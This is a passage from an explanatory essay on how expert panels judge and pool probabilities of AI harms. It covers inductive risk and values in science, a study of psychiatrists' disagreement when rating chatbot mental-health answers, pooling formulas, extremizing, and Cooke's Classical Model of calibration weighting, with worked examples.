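4. Therefore scientists, in their role as scientists, make value judgments.

Rudner's examples were a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. We rightly want more certainty about the drug. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk", and the argument is now named after that term (Henschen, *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk*).

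Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the first premise and argued that scientists should assign probabilities and leave decisions to the people who use those probabilities. Suppose a laboratory is testing a batch of polio vaccine. A doctor vaccinating children needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet vaccinating pet monkeys does. A single verdict of safe or unsafe can't suit both, but if the laboratory reports the probability that the batch is safe, each can apply their own standard.

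Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 0.2 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.2, which again requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than they accept other hypotheses, but he conceded that this was one of the strongest objections to the view.

Jeffrey also criticised caution as a general rule. Under the *minimax* rule, people choose the option with the least bad worst case. The statistician Abraham Wald had shown that following this rule usually amounts to assuming the least favourable probabilities. Jeffrey pointed out that this treats nature as if it responded to human likes and dislikes. Ben's 50% has the same fault, since being worse doesn't make a harm more likely. Jeffrey accepted that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but had no account of when.

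Heather Douglas later defended Rudner's conclusion by looking at the choices scientists make before they calculate a probability. *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* describes a 1978 study in which researchers gave rats dioxin, a toxic chemical, and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how much cancer they showed. A pathologist who counts doubtful slides as cancer risks unnecessary regulation, and one who counts them as healthy risks leaving people exposed. Maine weakened its water-quality standards because of an industry-sponsored re-evaluation. Someone given only a probability based on one set of readings could not undo the choices behind it.

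Douglas says in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that values can help decide how much evidence to demand, given how bad an error would be, but that they have no place in the argument for what is true. Wanting a chemical to be safe, for example, is no evidence that it is. Evidence and values remain distinct even when a single number reflects both.

Jeffrey's advice is sound for the probabilities that a panel estimating AI harms reports, because a judge who inflates them takes a decision away from whoever will use the figures. But Douglas's point applies to the evidence behind those probabilities. A researcher who counts dependent teenagers has to decide whether a girl who hides her phone from her parents is dependent or behaving like an ordinary fifteen-year-old. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that advisers can't avoid value judgments, partly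 because of the form their reports have to take. For example, a judge with only a vague hunch still has to write down a number. This doesn't make the gap between 0.8 and 0.2 a value disagreement, but the organisers should ask Ana and Ben how they treated borderline cases before calling it purely factual.

### If values can be mistaken

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On that view, Ben's belief that a lost year of friendships is worse than losing £5,000 could be wrong in much the same way as a forecast. Rudner seems to have hoped for something similar, since he ends his paper by asking which value decisions scientists ought to make and calling for a "science of ethics".

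If moral realism is true, an average of valuations could be an estimate of the correct valuation instead of a compromise. With enough judges, some of their moral errors might cancel out, though judges from one profession or country may well share the same errors. Giving more weight to better moral judges would also make sense in principle, but they are hard to identify. Organisers can test forecasters on seed questions, but they have no agreed list of correct valuations for testing moral judges. They could catch some mistakes by checking that a judge's valuations are consistent and well informed, although two careful people can pass both checks and still disagree. Realism therefore affects how to interpret a pooled valuation more than how to calculate it.

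### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, claim to have found disagreement that comes from principled differences rather than error. Three psychiatrists rated 360 answers that four AI models gave to invented messages about mental health. They scored each answer from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, including the severity and likelihood of harm, empathy, and how clearly the chatbot explained its limits. They had first practised with the rubric together for 90 minutes.

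The psychiatrists agreed poorly. Jafari and colleagues measured reliability as the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between answers. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors and was 0.186 for severity of harm, all below the conventional minimum of 0.40. Reliability can be this low even when raters give similar scores. The psychiatrists' average severity scores were 4.32, 3.94 and 4.73, where 5 means no foreseeable harm. When most answers score near the top of the scale, they differ little from one another, so even small disagreements between raters produce low reliability.

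The study also compared types of risk by measuring how far, on average, the three ratings of an answer were from their mean. Ratings of 3, 4 and 5, for example, have a mean deviation of about 0.67. The mean deviation was 0.598 for answers that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.461 for answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Jafari and colleagues say disagreement was highest on the most safety-critical items, and suggest that the psychiatrists tolerated different amounts of risk and disagreed about how directive a chatbot should be.

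The gap between suicide and ADHD is probably real but small, at 0.137 of a point (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256). The highest figure in the study was 0.602, for answers that might reinforce hallucinations. All the figures average over the eight factors, so they include disagreements about empathy and relevance as well as harm. Disagreement about facts could also explain the suicide result. One psychiatrist told the interviewers that the profession is only 54% accurate at predicting suicide risk, and another said that raters had to imagine who was receiving each answer and might imagine different people. Raters who are guessing about different patients could easily disagree about what will happen to them.

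The interviews provide the best evidence for differing clinical stances. Rater A looked first for anything that could hurt someone, Rater B cared most about whether a person would go on to seek help, and Rater C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances. On explaining the chatbot's limits, Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A scored 4. Carelessness can't explain this gap. Rater C gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly said that it was an AI and not a professional, while Rater A was satisfied if it didn't claim to be providing therapy and suggested professional help.

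But the rubric may have caused part of this gap. Level 4 requires both a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation to seek professional care where needed. Level 2 describes an answer that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. An answer that sensibly sends the user to a doctor but has no disclaimer fits neither level, so Raters A and C may have resolved this ambiguity differently. Their choices probably reflected their values too, so misreading and value disagreement overlap here again.

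The harm scores fit the explanation less well. Jafari and colleagues take Rater C's high scores for severity and likelihood to mean that Rater C saw the most harm, and so treat them as part of a consistently strict outlook. But their rubric defines a high score as little or no harm. If Rater C followed it, Rater C saw the least harm of the three, and Rater B saw more than the supposedly safety-first Rater A. Either way, Rater C did not simply mark everything low.

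Severity and likelihood scores also had a correlation of 0.914, so asking raters for separate scores did little to distinguish the two. Jafari and colleagues interpret the correlation as a sign that the raters relied on an overall impression of risk, though some of it comes from the rubric, because a harmless answer should score 5 on both.

Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so it's impossible to tell how much of the spread was noise, as Jafari and colleagues acknowledge. And because there was only one psychiatrist per stance, the effect of a clinical philosophy can't be separated from one person's habits. Differing stances plausibly explain the disagreement about disclaimers, but for the suicide items that explanation is still a guess. A much better test would have been to have each psychiatrist rate forty answers again, with the patient and the outcome fixed.

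Jafari and colleagues make a stronger case when they warn about averaging. If Rater A scores an answer 4 because it explains its limits and Rater C scores it 2, the average is 3. In the rubric, a 3 means the answer has a partial disclaimer but is still slightly too directive, which may not be how either psychiatrist saw it.

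## Equal weighting

Equal weighting gives each judge the same weight, but organisers still have to choose a formula for combining the judgments. Suppose one judge puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and another puts it at 0.12%, the final medians of the worried and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project. Two standard formulas give very different results: the average of the probabilities is about 10.1%, while the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 1.7%.

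### Four formulas

The *linear pool* is the ordinary average. If *n* judges give probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

linear pool = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

For the two judges, this is (20% + 0.12%) ÷ 2, or 10.06%.

The *logarithmic pool* starts from the geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities and takes the *n*th root. Here √(0.20 × 0.0012) is about 1.5%. But the same calculation gives "no catastrophe" 89.4%, so the two figures add up to only 91%. Scaling both up until they total 100% gives 1.7%:

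logarithmic pool = *c* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

where *c* is the number that makes the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 1. On a yes-or-no question, averaging the judges' *log-odds* gives the same answer. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 20% means odds of 0.25, and log-odds are the logarithm of that number.

The *median* is the middle answer once the organisers have put all the answers in order:

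median = the answer in position (*n* + 1) ÷ 2

With an even number of judges, the median is the average of the two middle answers, so for two judges it is again 10.06%. When a question has several outcomes, their medians may not sum to 100%. If three judges give three outcomes probabilities of 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60, each outcome has a median of 30%, for a total of 90%.

*Quantile averaging* is for quantities, such as the amount of money that fraudsters will steal. A judge's 5% quantile is the amount that the judge thinks the true figure has a 5% chance of falling below. The organisers average the judges' 5% quantiles, then their 95% quantiles, and so on for any other quantile *r*:

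*Q*(*r*) = (*Q*₁(*r*) + *Q*₂(*r*) + … + *Q*ₙ(*r*)) ÷ *n*

Suppose one judge gives a 90% range of $1 billion to $3 billion, and another gives $11 billion to $13 billion. Quantile averaging produces a range of $6 billion to $8 billion, which both judges consider very unlikely. A linear pool would keep the two clusters separate, so readers could see that the panel is split. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, warn that unwary practitioners often average quantiles because it is easy. They report that in 18 of 33 expert studies, quantile averaging gave results so overconfident that a standard statistical test rejected them as inaccurate. The best individual expert failed the same test in only seven studies.

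The choice between 10.1% and 1.7% depends partly on what the disagreement means. The linear pool suits someone who thinks one of the two judges is right but can't tell which. If the sceptic had said 0.0012% instead of 0.12%, the linear pool would still be about 10%, while the logarithmic pool would fall to 0.17%. The logarithmic pool's sensitivity to very low estimates is useful when the sceptic has strong evidence. But for an event without precedent, few judges can have evidence that separates one chance in a thousand from one in a hundred thousand, so it's risky to let the answer depend so heavily on that difference.

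### Why averaging helps

For the ordinary average, there is an exact reason:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the judges − variance of their judgments

Suppose three judges estimate that AI-written fraud will empty 20,000, 50,000 and 80,000 accounts, and the true number is 40,000. If we count accounts in thousands, the judges' squared errors are 400, 100 and 1,600, which average 700. Their estimates have a mean of 50 and a variance of 600. The mean is off by 10, so its squared error is 100, which equals 700 − 600. The mean does better than a typical judge because two judges guessed too high and one guessed too low.

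Now suppose all three had relied on a crime survey that counted 30,000 accounts too many, so that their estimates were 50,000, 80,000 and 110,000. The average squared error rises to 2,200 and the squared error of the mean to 1,600. Averaging still reduces the squared error by 600, the variance of the estimates, but it can't remove the survey's mistake, because that mistake raised all three estimates by the same amount.

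The identity also works for probabilities, if an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. Ana gave harm A, teenagers' dependence on a chatbot, a likelihood of 0.8, and Ben gave it 0.2. Whatever happens, their average of 0.5 will have a squared error of 0.25, while their own squared errors will average 0.34. But one of them will have a squared error of only 0.04. Averaging therefore gives a smaller squared error than the judges' mean squared error, but not necessarily a smaller one than the best judge's. The identity assumes that there is a true answer, and for valuations there may not be one.

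Adding judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, all the judges are equally accurate and the errors of any two have the same correlation, *ρ*. Then:

equivalent number of independent judges = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

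If the correlation between judges' errors is 0.5, ten judges are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and no panel is equivalent to more than two. If the correlation were only 0.2, the 272 experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues would be equivalent to about five.

### Merging outcomes and updating on evidence

No method of pooling judgments has every property organisers might want. Genest and Zidek's *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986) surveys the early theory, and Dietrich and List's *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014) explains the main trade-offs.

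Ideally, the pooled chance of an event shouldn't change when organisers divide the event into smaller categories. Suppose two judges both think there is a 50% chance that a new chatbot will harm its teenage users. The first divides this into a 40% chance of mild harm and a 10% chance of severe harm, and the second into 10% mild and 40% severe. The linear pool gives 25% to each level, so the total chance of harm is still 50%. The logarithmic pool gives about 22% to each level, or 44% in total, although it would have given 50% if the organisers had asked only about harm overall.

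When there are more than two possible outcomes, linear pools are the only pooling methods that base the probability of each event solely on the judges' answers about that event and also adopt any opinion that all the judges share. Dietrich and List point out that the linear pool therefore protects against an organiser influencing the result by adding or removing categories.

Another desirable property concerns new evidence. Suppose Ana and Ben read a study whose result was four times as likely if harm A will occur as if it won't. By *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for revising probabilities, each multiplies their odds by four. The organisers could pool the revised probabilities or apply the same evidence to the figure they had already pooled.

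| | Before the study | After the study |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 94% |
| Ben | 20% | 50% |
| Linear pool of their revised answers | 50% | 72% |
| Linear pool, revised directly | 50% | 80% |
| Logarithmic pool, either way | 50% | 80% |

With the linear pool, the result depends on whether panel members update on a new study before or after their judgments are combined, so someone who controls when the study comes out could influence the panel's figure. The logarithmic pool avoids this. Genest proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain conditions, it is the only pool that does. Dietrich and List find those conditions technical and not especially compelling in themselves.

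A supporter of the linear pool could reply that the study should also change each judge's weight. If the result had an 80% chance of appearing when harm A is on its way and a 20% chance otherwise, Ana's beliefs implied a 68% chance of seeing it and Ben's implied 32%. Weighting their revised answers by 68 to 32 brings the linear pool back to 80%. This is a good reply, but it means the weights stop being equal as soon as the first evidence arrives.

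Linear pools also cause trouble when analysts multiply probabilities along a chain of events. Martini and Sprenger (2015) note in *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise* that even when all judges consider two events independent, their linear pool may imply that the events are linked. Suppose a cyberattack needs two independent steps, and Ana gives each step an 80% chance of success while Ben gives each 20%. Their estimates for the whole attack are 64% and 4%, which average 34%. Averaging each step first and then multiplying gives 50% × 50%, or 25%. The 34% is the average of the judges' estimates for the attack itself, so organisers should pool at the end of the chain where they can.

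With the logarithmic pool, the pooled probability is zero if any judge gives a probability of zero. A judge who considers an AI-assisted bioweapon attack impossible because nobody has recorded one would therefore overrule the rest of the panel.

### Extremizing

Even if every judge is well calibrated, their linear pool is usually underconfident (too close to the middle). Ranjan and Gneiting proved this in 2010, and *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives an example that helps explain it. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks one at random, and two judges each see a flip and estimate the chance that it is the two-headed coin. A judge who sees heads should say 2/3, since heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, and a judge who sees tails should say 0.

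Suppose the judges see separate flips. If both see heads, their average probability that the coin is two-headed is 2/3, but the right answer given two heads is 4/5. If one sees heads and the other tails, their average is 1/3, but the right answer is 0 because tails proves that the coin is fair. Both judges are perfectly calibrated, yet the average is too close to 1/2 in each case. As *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) explains, each judge has seen only part of the evidence, so the combined evidence should usually move the answer further than one judge's share did.

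*Extremizing* tries to correct this by pushing the pooled figure away from the middle. One common formula raises the pooled odds to a power *a* greater than 1:

extremized odds = (pooled odds)^*a*

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* gives a second argument for using the median. A judge who believes 2% can carelessly write 12% but can't write −8%. Random errors near either end of the scale therefore pull the average towards 50% but don't have this effect on the median.

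The argument from partial evidence applies only if the judges have different evidence. If both had watched the same flip, 2/3 would be right. The judges report 2/3 in either case, so organisers can't tell from the numbers how much to extremize the average. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), the average from a team that works closely together needs little extremizing, while forecasts from very different sources need a lot.

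Shared evidence can even make the average too extreme. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) describes two judges who estimate the chance that a borrower will default. Each starts at 50% and then sees the records of two earlier borrowers, one of whom is the same for both judges. The first judge sees two defaults and estimates 75%, while the second sees one and estimates 50%. Both of the first judge's borrowers defaulted, so the shared borrower must be the one default the second judge saw. That makes two defaults among three borrowers, and the correct estimate is 60%. The average is 62.5% because it counts the shared default twice.

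Lichtendahl and colleagues also object to measuring extremity from 50%. If it rains in Phoenix on about 10% of days, a forecast of 40% is more extreme than one of 30%, because it is further from the usual rate. For AI catastrophe, measuring from a base rate could reverse the direction of the correction. With *a* set to 1.5, the common formula lowers the linear pool of 10.06% to 3.6%. But if the judges had started from a base rate of 1% and moved up as they learned more, applying the same power to the distance from that base rate would raise the pool to 27%. The argument about random errors still favours a lower figure, so the two reasons for extremizing would then support opposite corrections.

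With enough past outcomes, organisers could test which correction works. Lichtendahl and colleagues fitted theirs to three statistical models' forecasts for about a million home loans and 73,000 used cars, and the correction was more accurate than existing methods. A panel on AI catastrophe has no such record and no agreed base rate. Its organisers would do better to publish the unadjusted pool than to choose a power that could move the answer from 10% to either 4% or 27%.

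### The weights that recruitment sets

Equal weights look neutral. Martini and Sprenger think they matter most where it is hard to justify giving anyone special weight, and mention that most democracies guarantee equal votes in their constitutions. But a panel differs from an election because its organisers, rather than the law, decide who takes part. If they invite more people from one school of thought, that school has more weight.

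The table below shows the effect on a panel of 22 judges, assuming for simplicity that every sceptic estimates 0.12% and every worried judge estimates 20%.

| Panel | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 sceptics, 4 worried | 3.7% | 0.3% | 0.12% |
| 11 sceptics, 11 worried | 10.1% | 1.7% | 10.1% |
| 4 sceptics, 18 worried | 16.4% | 8.7% | 20% |

The judges give the same answers in every row. The median, which many people choose because a few extreme answers can't distort it, is the most sensitive here to who is recruited. With 12 sceptics and 10 worried judges it would be 0.12%, and with the numbers reversed it would be 20%. Real judges' answers are more spread out, which would soften the jump, but a panel with two distant camps will behave in much the same way.

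Organisers can also give extra weight to a single piece of evidence without noticing. Suppose ten judges say 20% because they have all read the same report, and two others, each with separate evidence, say 2%. The linear pool is 17%, but it would be 8% if the report counted only once. Counting it once may give it too little weight, because ten people who have each checked its reasoning provide more reassurance than one. The right weight is probably between one judge and ten, and organisers can't estimate it unless they ask the judges where their answers came from.

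Giving each school of thought the same total weight would make the result depend less on how many people from each school accepted the invitation. But someone then has to decide what counts as a school, and splitting the worried judges into those who fear misuse and those who fear loss of control would give them twice the weight of any other school. Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be justified as fair to the judges, but not as a way to reflect the evidence. Fairness is a weaker defence when the organisers chose the judges, so the organisers should at least publish how they recruited the panel and show each main group's answers separately.

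## Weighting judges by tested calibration

Organisers who suspect some judges are better than others can use performance weighting, which bases each judge's weight on their answers to seed questions. The best-known version is the *Classical Model*, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. It gives more weight to judges whose stated uncertainty is about right and whose ranges are still fairly narrow. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions, food-borne disease and melting ice sheets.

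### How the Classical Model works

A study usually has 10 to 15 seed questions. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a panel of 48 experts on food-borne illness in the US, who were asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef from 2016 tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues) advises organisers to choose seed questions that require the same knowledge as the real ones and that nobody can easily guess. Where possible, the questions should concern the future, and at least two people who know the field should check that they are fair.

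For every question, each judge gives a 5% quantile, a median and a 95% quantile. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If a judge is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the 5% quantile, 45% between the 5% quantile and the median, 45% between the median and the 95% quantile, and 5% above the 95% quantile.

**Calibration score.** The organisers count how many true answers landed in each bin. If *N* is the number of seed questions, *s*₁ to *s*₄ are the observed shares and *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the expected ones, then:

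calibration statistic = 2*N* × [*s*₁ ln(*s*₁ ÷ *p*₁) + … + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄ ÷ *p*₄)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and an empty bin adds nothing to the statistic. The statistic is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. A likelihood-ratio test converts the statistic into a *p-value*, the probability that a perfectly calibrated judge would get a statistic at least this large. With four bins, the p-value comes from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The judge's calibration score is this p-value.

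**Information score.** A judge can be well calibrated and still useless, for example by giving enormous ranges. For each seed question, the organisers therefore take the smallest range that contains the true answer and every judge's quantiles, and extend it by 10% at each end. They then compare the judge's answer with an even spread of probability across that range. If *r*₁ to *r*₄ are the shares of the range that the judge's four bins take up, then:

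information = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁ ÷ *r*₁) + … + *p*₄ ln(*p*₄ ÷ *r*₄)

An even spread scores zero, and a concentrated one scores more. The judge's information score is the average over all the seed questions.

**Weights.** Each judge's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, unless the calibration score falls below a cut-off, in which case the weight is zero:

weight ∝ calibration score × information score

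Organisers usually use software to set the cut-off. The software tries each possible value, scores the resulting pool on the seed questions as if the pool were another judge, and keeps the value that gives the highest combined score.

**Pooling.** Finally, the organisers use these weights in a linear pool of the judges' answers to the real questions.

### Twenty seed questions

Carla and Dan, two more imaginary judges, have each answered 20 seed questions.

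| Judge | Below 5% quantile | 5% quantile to median | Median to 95% quantile | Above 95% quantile | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dan | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 12.45 | 0.006 |

Carla's results match the expected shares exactly. Dan's ranges should have missed two true answers but missed eight. His statistic is:

2 × 20 × [0.2 ln(0.2 ÷ 0.05) + 0.3 ln(0.3 ÷ 0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3 ÷ 0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2 ÷ 0.05)] = 12.45

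A perfectly calibrated judge would do this badly only about six times in a thousand.

Suppose the range for each seed question runs from 0 to 100 because other panel members gave very wide answers. Carla's three quantiles are typically 30, 50 and 70, which gives her an information score of 0.55. Dan's are 40, 50 and 60, so his ranges are half as wide and his score is 1.15. Multiplying each judge's calibration score by their information score gives 0.55 for Carla and 0.007 for Dan. If nobody else gets any weight, Carla has 98.8% and Dan has 1.2%. A calibration cut-off of 0.05 would exclude Dan.

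Carla puts the chance that AI-written fraud will cost more than $1 billion next year at 30%, and Dan puts it at 80%. Weighting their estimates equally gives 55%, and weighting them by performance on the test questions gives 31%.

Dan's narrow ranges earned him twice Carla's information score, but this made almost no difference because an expert's weight depends mostly on calibration. Colson and Cooke note that in a panel of five experts with ten seed questions, calibration scores commonly vary by a factor of 10,000, while a factor of two is a notable difference in information.

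The scores also depend on the length of the test. If Dan had answered ten seed questions with the same proportions (2, 3, 3 and 2), his calibration score would be about 0.10. Carla couldn't match the expected shares exactly, because they don't give whole numbers of answers, but the closest result (1, 4, 4 and 1) scores 0.83. Dan's weight would then be about 20%, and the pooled answer would be 40% instead of 31%. Dan would be just as overconfident, but ten questions provide weaker evidence of it. The calibration score measures the strength of the evidence against a judge, not the size of the judge's errors, so scores from tests of different lengths aren't comparable.

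A single answer can greatly change a judge's calibration score. When Hemming and colleagues scored 58 people on 13 questions about the future of the Great Barrier Reef, the highest possible score was 0.93, but one more true answer outside a judge's ranges would reduce it to 0.53. They also point out that a judge whose median was exactly right on nine out of ten questions could fail the test, because exact hits all go into the bin below the median, where only 45% of the answers belong. Such perfect guesses are rare, but the example shows that the score doesn't measure how close a judge's best estimates are to the truth.

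### Evidence against equal weighting

Colson and Cooke compared the two methods in 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions each. Performance weighting had the higher combined score (calibration times information) in 32 of them. But they used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test the result (an *in-sample* comparison), which gave performance weighting a built-in advantage.

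A proper test would use the answers to the real questions, but organisers seldom learn them. Colson and Cooke instead used *cross-validation*. They set the weights with about 80% of a study's seed questions, scored the pool on the rest, and averaged the results over every such split. Performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would have a probability of about 0.001. In cross-validation, the combined score for performance weighting was typically about 1.4 times that of equal weighting, compared with about 3.4 times in-sample.

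Performance weighting produced about twice as much information as equal weighting, but its calibration score was about three quarters as high. Given these results, someone who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence could choose equal weights.

Justin Eggstaff and colleagues had earlier cross-validated 62 studies using every possible division of the seed questions. According to Colson and Cooke, performance weighting won in 45 of them. Its median was also closer to the true answer in 74% of 75 million test predictions, but these predictions are far from independent because they reuse the same seed questions in different combinations. After removing studies that overlapped or that Eggstaff had split into parts, Colson and Cooke counted 54 wins for performance weighting in 73 studies across the two datasets.

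Cooke and colleagues later extended the analysis to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 42 of the studies in cross-validation. Its average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. Neither figure is bad, since a perfectly calibrated judge would average 0.5 because luck alone makes the score vary evenly between 0 and 1. Performance weighting is modestly less calibrated, but it gives decision-makers narrower ranges. Doubling the information score roughly halves the width of a 90% range, which could turn a forecast of $1 billion to $9 billion in fraud losses into one of $3 billion to $7 billion.

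The same paper also compared errors in single best estimates. Averaging the experts' medians produced errors typically 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted pool and 1.46 times as large as those of the equally weighted pool. Errors under equal weighting were therefore only about 13% larger than under performance weighting. In the salmonella question, the average of the experts' medians was 533, while both pools had medians close to the true value of 200. Most of the improvement came from asking for ranges and pooling whole distributions, which organisers can do without seed questions. The comparison was in-sample, so the 13% probably overstates the advantage of performance weighting.

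Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both of these reviews, but the data are public. Hemming and colleagues, who usually work with a different protocol, got a more mixed result. They divided their 58 participants into eight groups and scored several ways of pooling each group's answers. The median combined score was 0.41 for equal weighting, and 0.50 or 0.60 for performance weighting with a cut-off, depending on the version. Performance weighting improved the information score but not calibration. In some groups, the versions with a cut-off gave less accurate best estimates than the group's median member. Hemming and colleagues conclude that performance weighting can help, but that nobody can guarantee in advance that it will.

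### The dispute over weights

Clemen (2008), in *Comments*, asked whether the Classical Model gives experts a reason to report their beliefs honestly on each question. There is some cause for concern, because the calibration score depends on the share of true answers that fall in each part of a judge's ranges across the whole test. Suppose a judge knows the subject so well that all 20 true answers will fall inside her ranges, ten on each side of her medians. Her calibration score would be only 0.24. She could raise it to a perfect 1 by deliberately spoiling two answers, so that one true value fell below her range and another above it.

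Defenders reply that the combined score, with its cut-off, rewards honesty in the long run, as the number of seed questions grows. They add that scoring each question separately also has problems. Colson and Cooke describe an expert who says that an unfamiliar coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Under a common question-by-question score, this expert gets the same total whether 100 tosses produce 50 heads or 100. The reply is reasonable, but ten seed questions are too few to rely on a long-run result. In practice, the better protection is that judges rarely know the answers well enough to miss some on purpose.

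Clemen also tested the method on questions that didn't set the weights. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke objected that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting, and Colson and Cooke explain the bias with a coin example. One judge gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both judges have the same weight and the pool gives heads 50%, which is right. If one tail is removed, the remaining tosses favour the first judge by four to one, so the pool gives only a 32% chance to the tail it has to predict. Removing a head causes the opposite error, so the pool always gives too low a probability to the removed result. This explanation is convincing, and it's one reason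 to give more weight to the later tests, which removed several questions at once.

A more basic objection is that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure, so unequal weights will mostly reflect noise. Bolger and Rowe argued this in 2015, as Hanea, McBride and colleagues recount in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. A judge may do badly because they were tired, distracted or unlucky in the choice of seed questions.

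Cooke and colleagues tested whether chance alone could explain the differences between judges in their 49 studies. They shuffled the answers to each seed question at random among the panel members, 1,000 times per study, to create imaginary judges with a mixture of different people's answers. If real judges differ only by luck, a real panel should score much like its shuffled versions. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels. Luck would produce only two or three such studies. In real panels, the bad answers tend to come from the same people, which leaves others with good records, while shuffling spreads the bad answers over everyone.

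This is strong evidence that some judges are consistently better at these tests. Cooke and colleagues also conclude that equal weighting can't be as good as performance weighting. That doesn't follow, because even real differences may be too small, or too hard to measure with a dozen questions, for the estimated weights to help.

In Cooke and colleagues' own example, a study on ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions. There are 560 ways to select 13 of those questions to set the weights, and eight experts received some weight in at least one of these selections. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the general method rather than any specific set of weights, but a panel's organisers have to publish an answer based on one specific set.

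Hanea and colleagues support performance weighting, but they found only a small benefit in their own test. They ran groups in a four-year forecasting tournament for US intelligence, with 150 participants and 155 questions, such as whether Turkey would release an imprisoned Kurdish leader before a given date. From the third year, they put the previous year's best forecasters together in a "super-group". It outperformed the other groups, which suggests that past results help predict future ones, although the difference in 2013–14 was not statistically significant. Applying Cooke's weights within the super-group improved its accuracy slightly, but this improvement was also not significant and was measured on the same questions used to set the weights. Since the group already consisted of good forecasters, there may have been little left for the weights to correct.

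Tournament participants who gave narrower ranges around their probabilities were not reliably more accurate, which is a reason not to treat confidence as a sign of skill. An information score is therefore useful only alongside a test of calibration.

Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, point out that the evidence for performance weighting comes from measurable quantities, such as the number of contaminated samples, rather than probabilities of events. Organisers need many more seed questions to test event probabilities. If a judge gives ten events a 20% chance each, there is an 11% chance that none will happen even if the judge is perfectly calibrated. If a judge gives each event a 0.12% chance, the sceptics' median for an AI catastrophe, organisers would need more than 800 events to expect even one to occur.

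These researchers therefore tried weights that need no seed questions, based on signs such as the quality of a judge's reasoning, engagement with the task and willingness to change an answer. Most of their methods beat the plain average and the median, but the differences between methods were usually small. Such weights may help when no test is possible, though they rely on an indirect guess about who will be right.

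### Seed questions that share a cause

The calibration score assumes that seed questions are independent, so that each one provides separate evidence about the judge. Suppose ten of the 20 questions are about next year's fraud losses in ten countries. If criminals everywhere start using a new voice-cloning tool, losses may rise above a judge's 95% quantile in all ten. The test would then count ten mistakes because the judge failed to foresee one event.

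Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, works out how much this matters. The main idea is to replace the number of seed questions with an *effective number*, which says how many independent questions would carry the same evidence:

effective number = actual number ÷ design effect

The *design effect* is 1 when the questions are independent and larger when their answers are positively correlated. If Dan's 20 questions had a design effect of 2, they would count as only ten independent questions. His statistic would fall from 12.45 to 6.22 and his calibration score would rise from 0.006 to 0.10, as if he had taken the shorter test.

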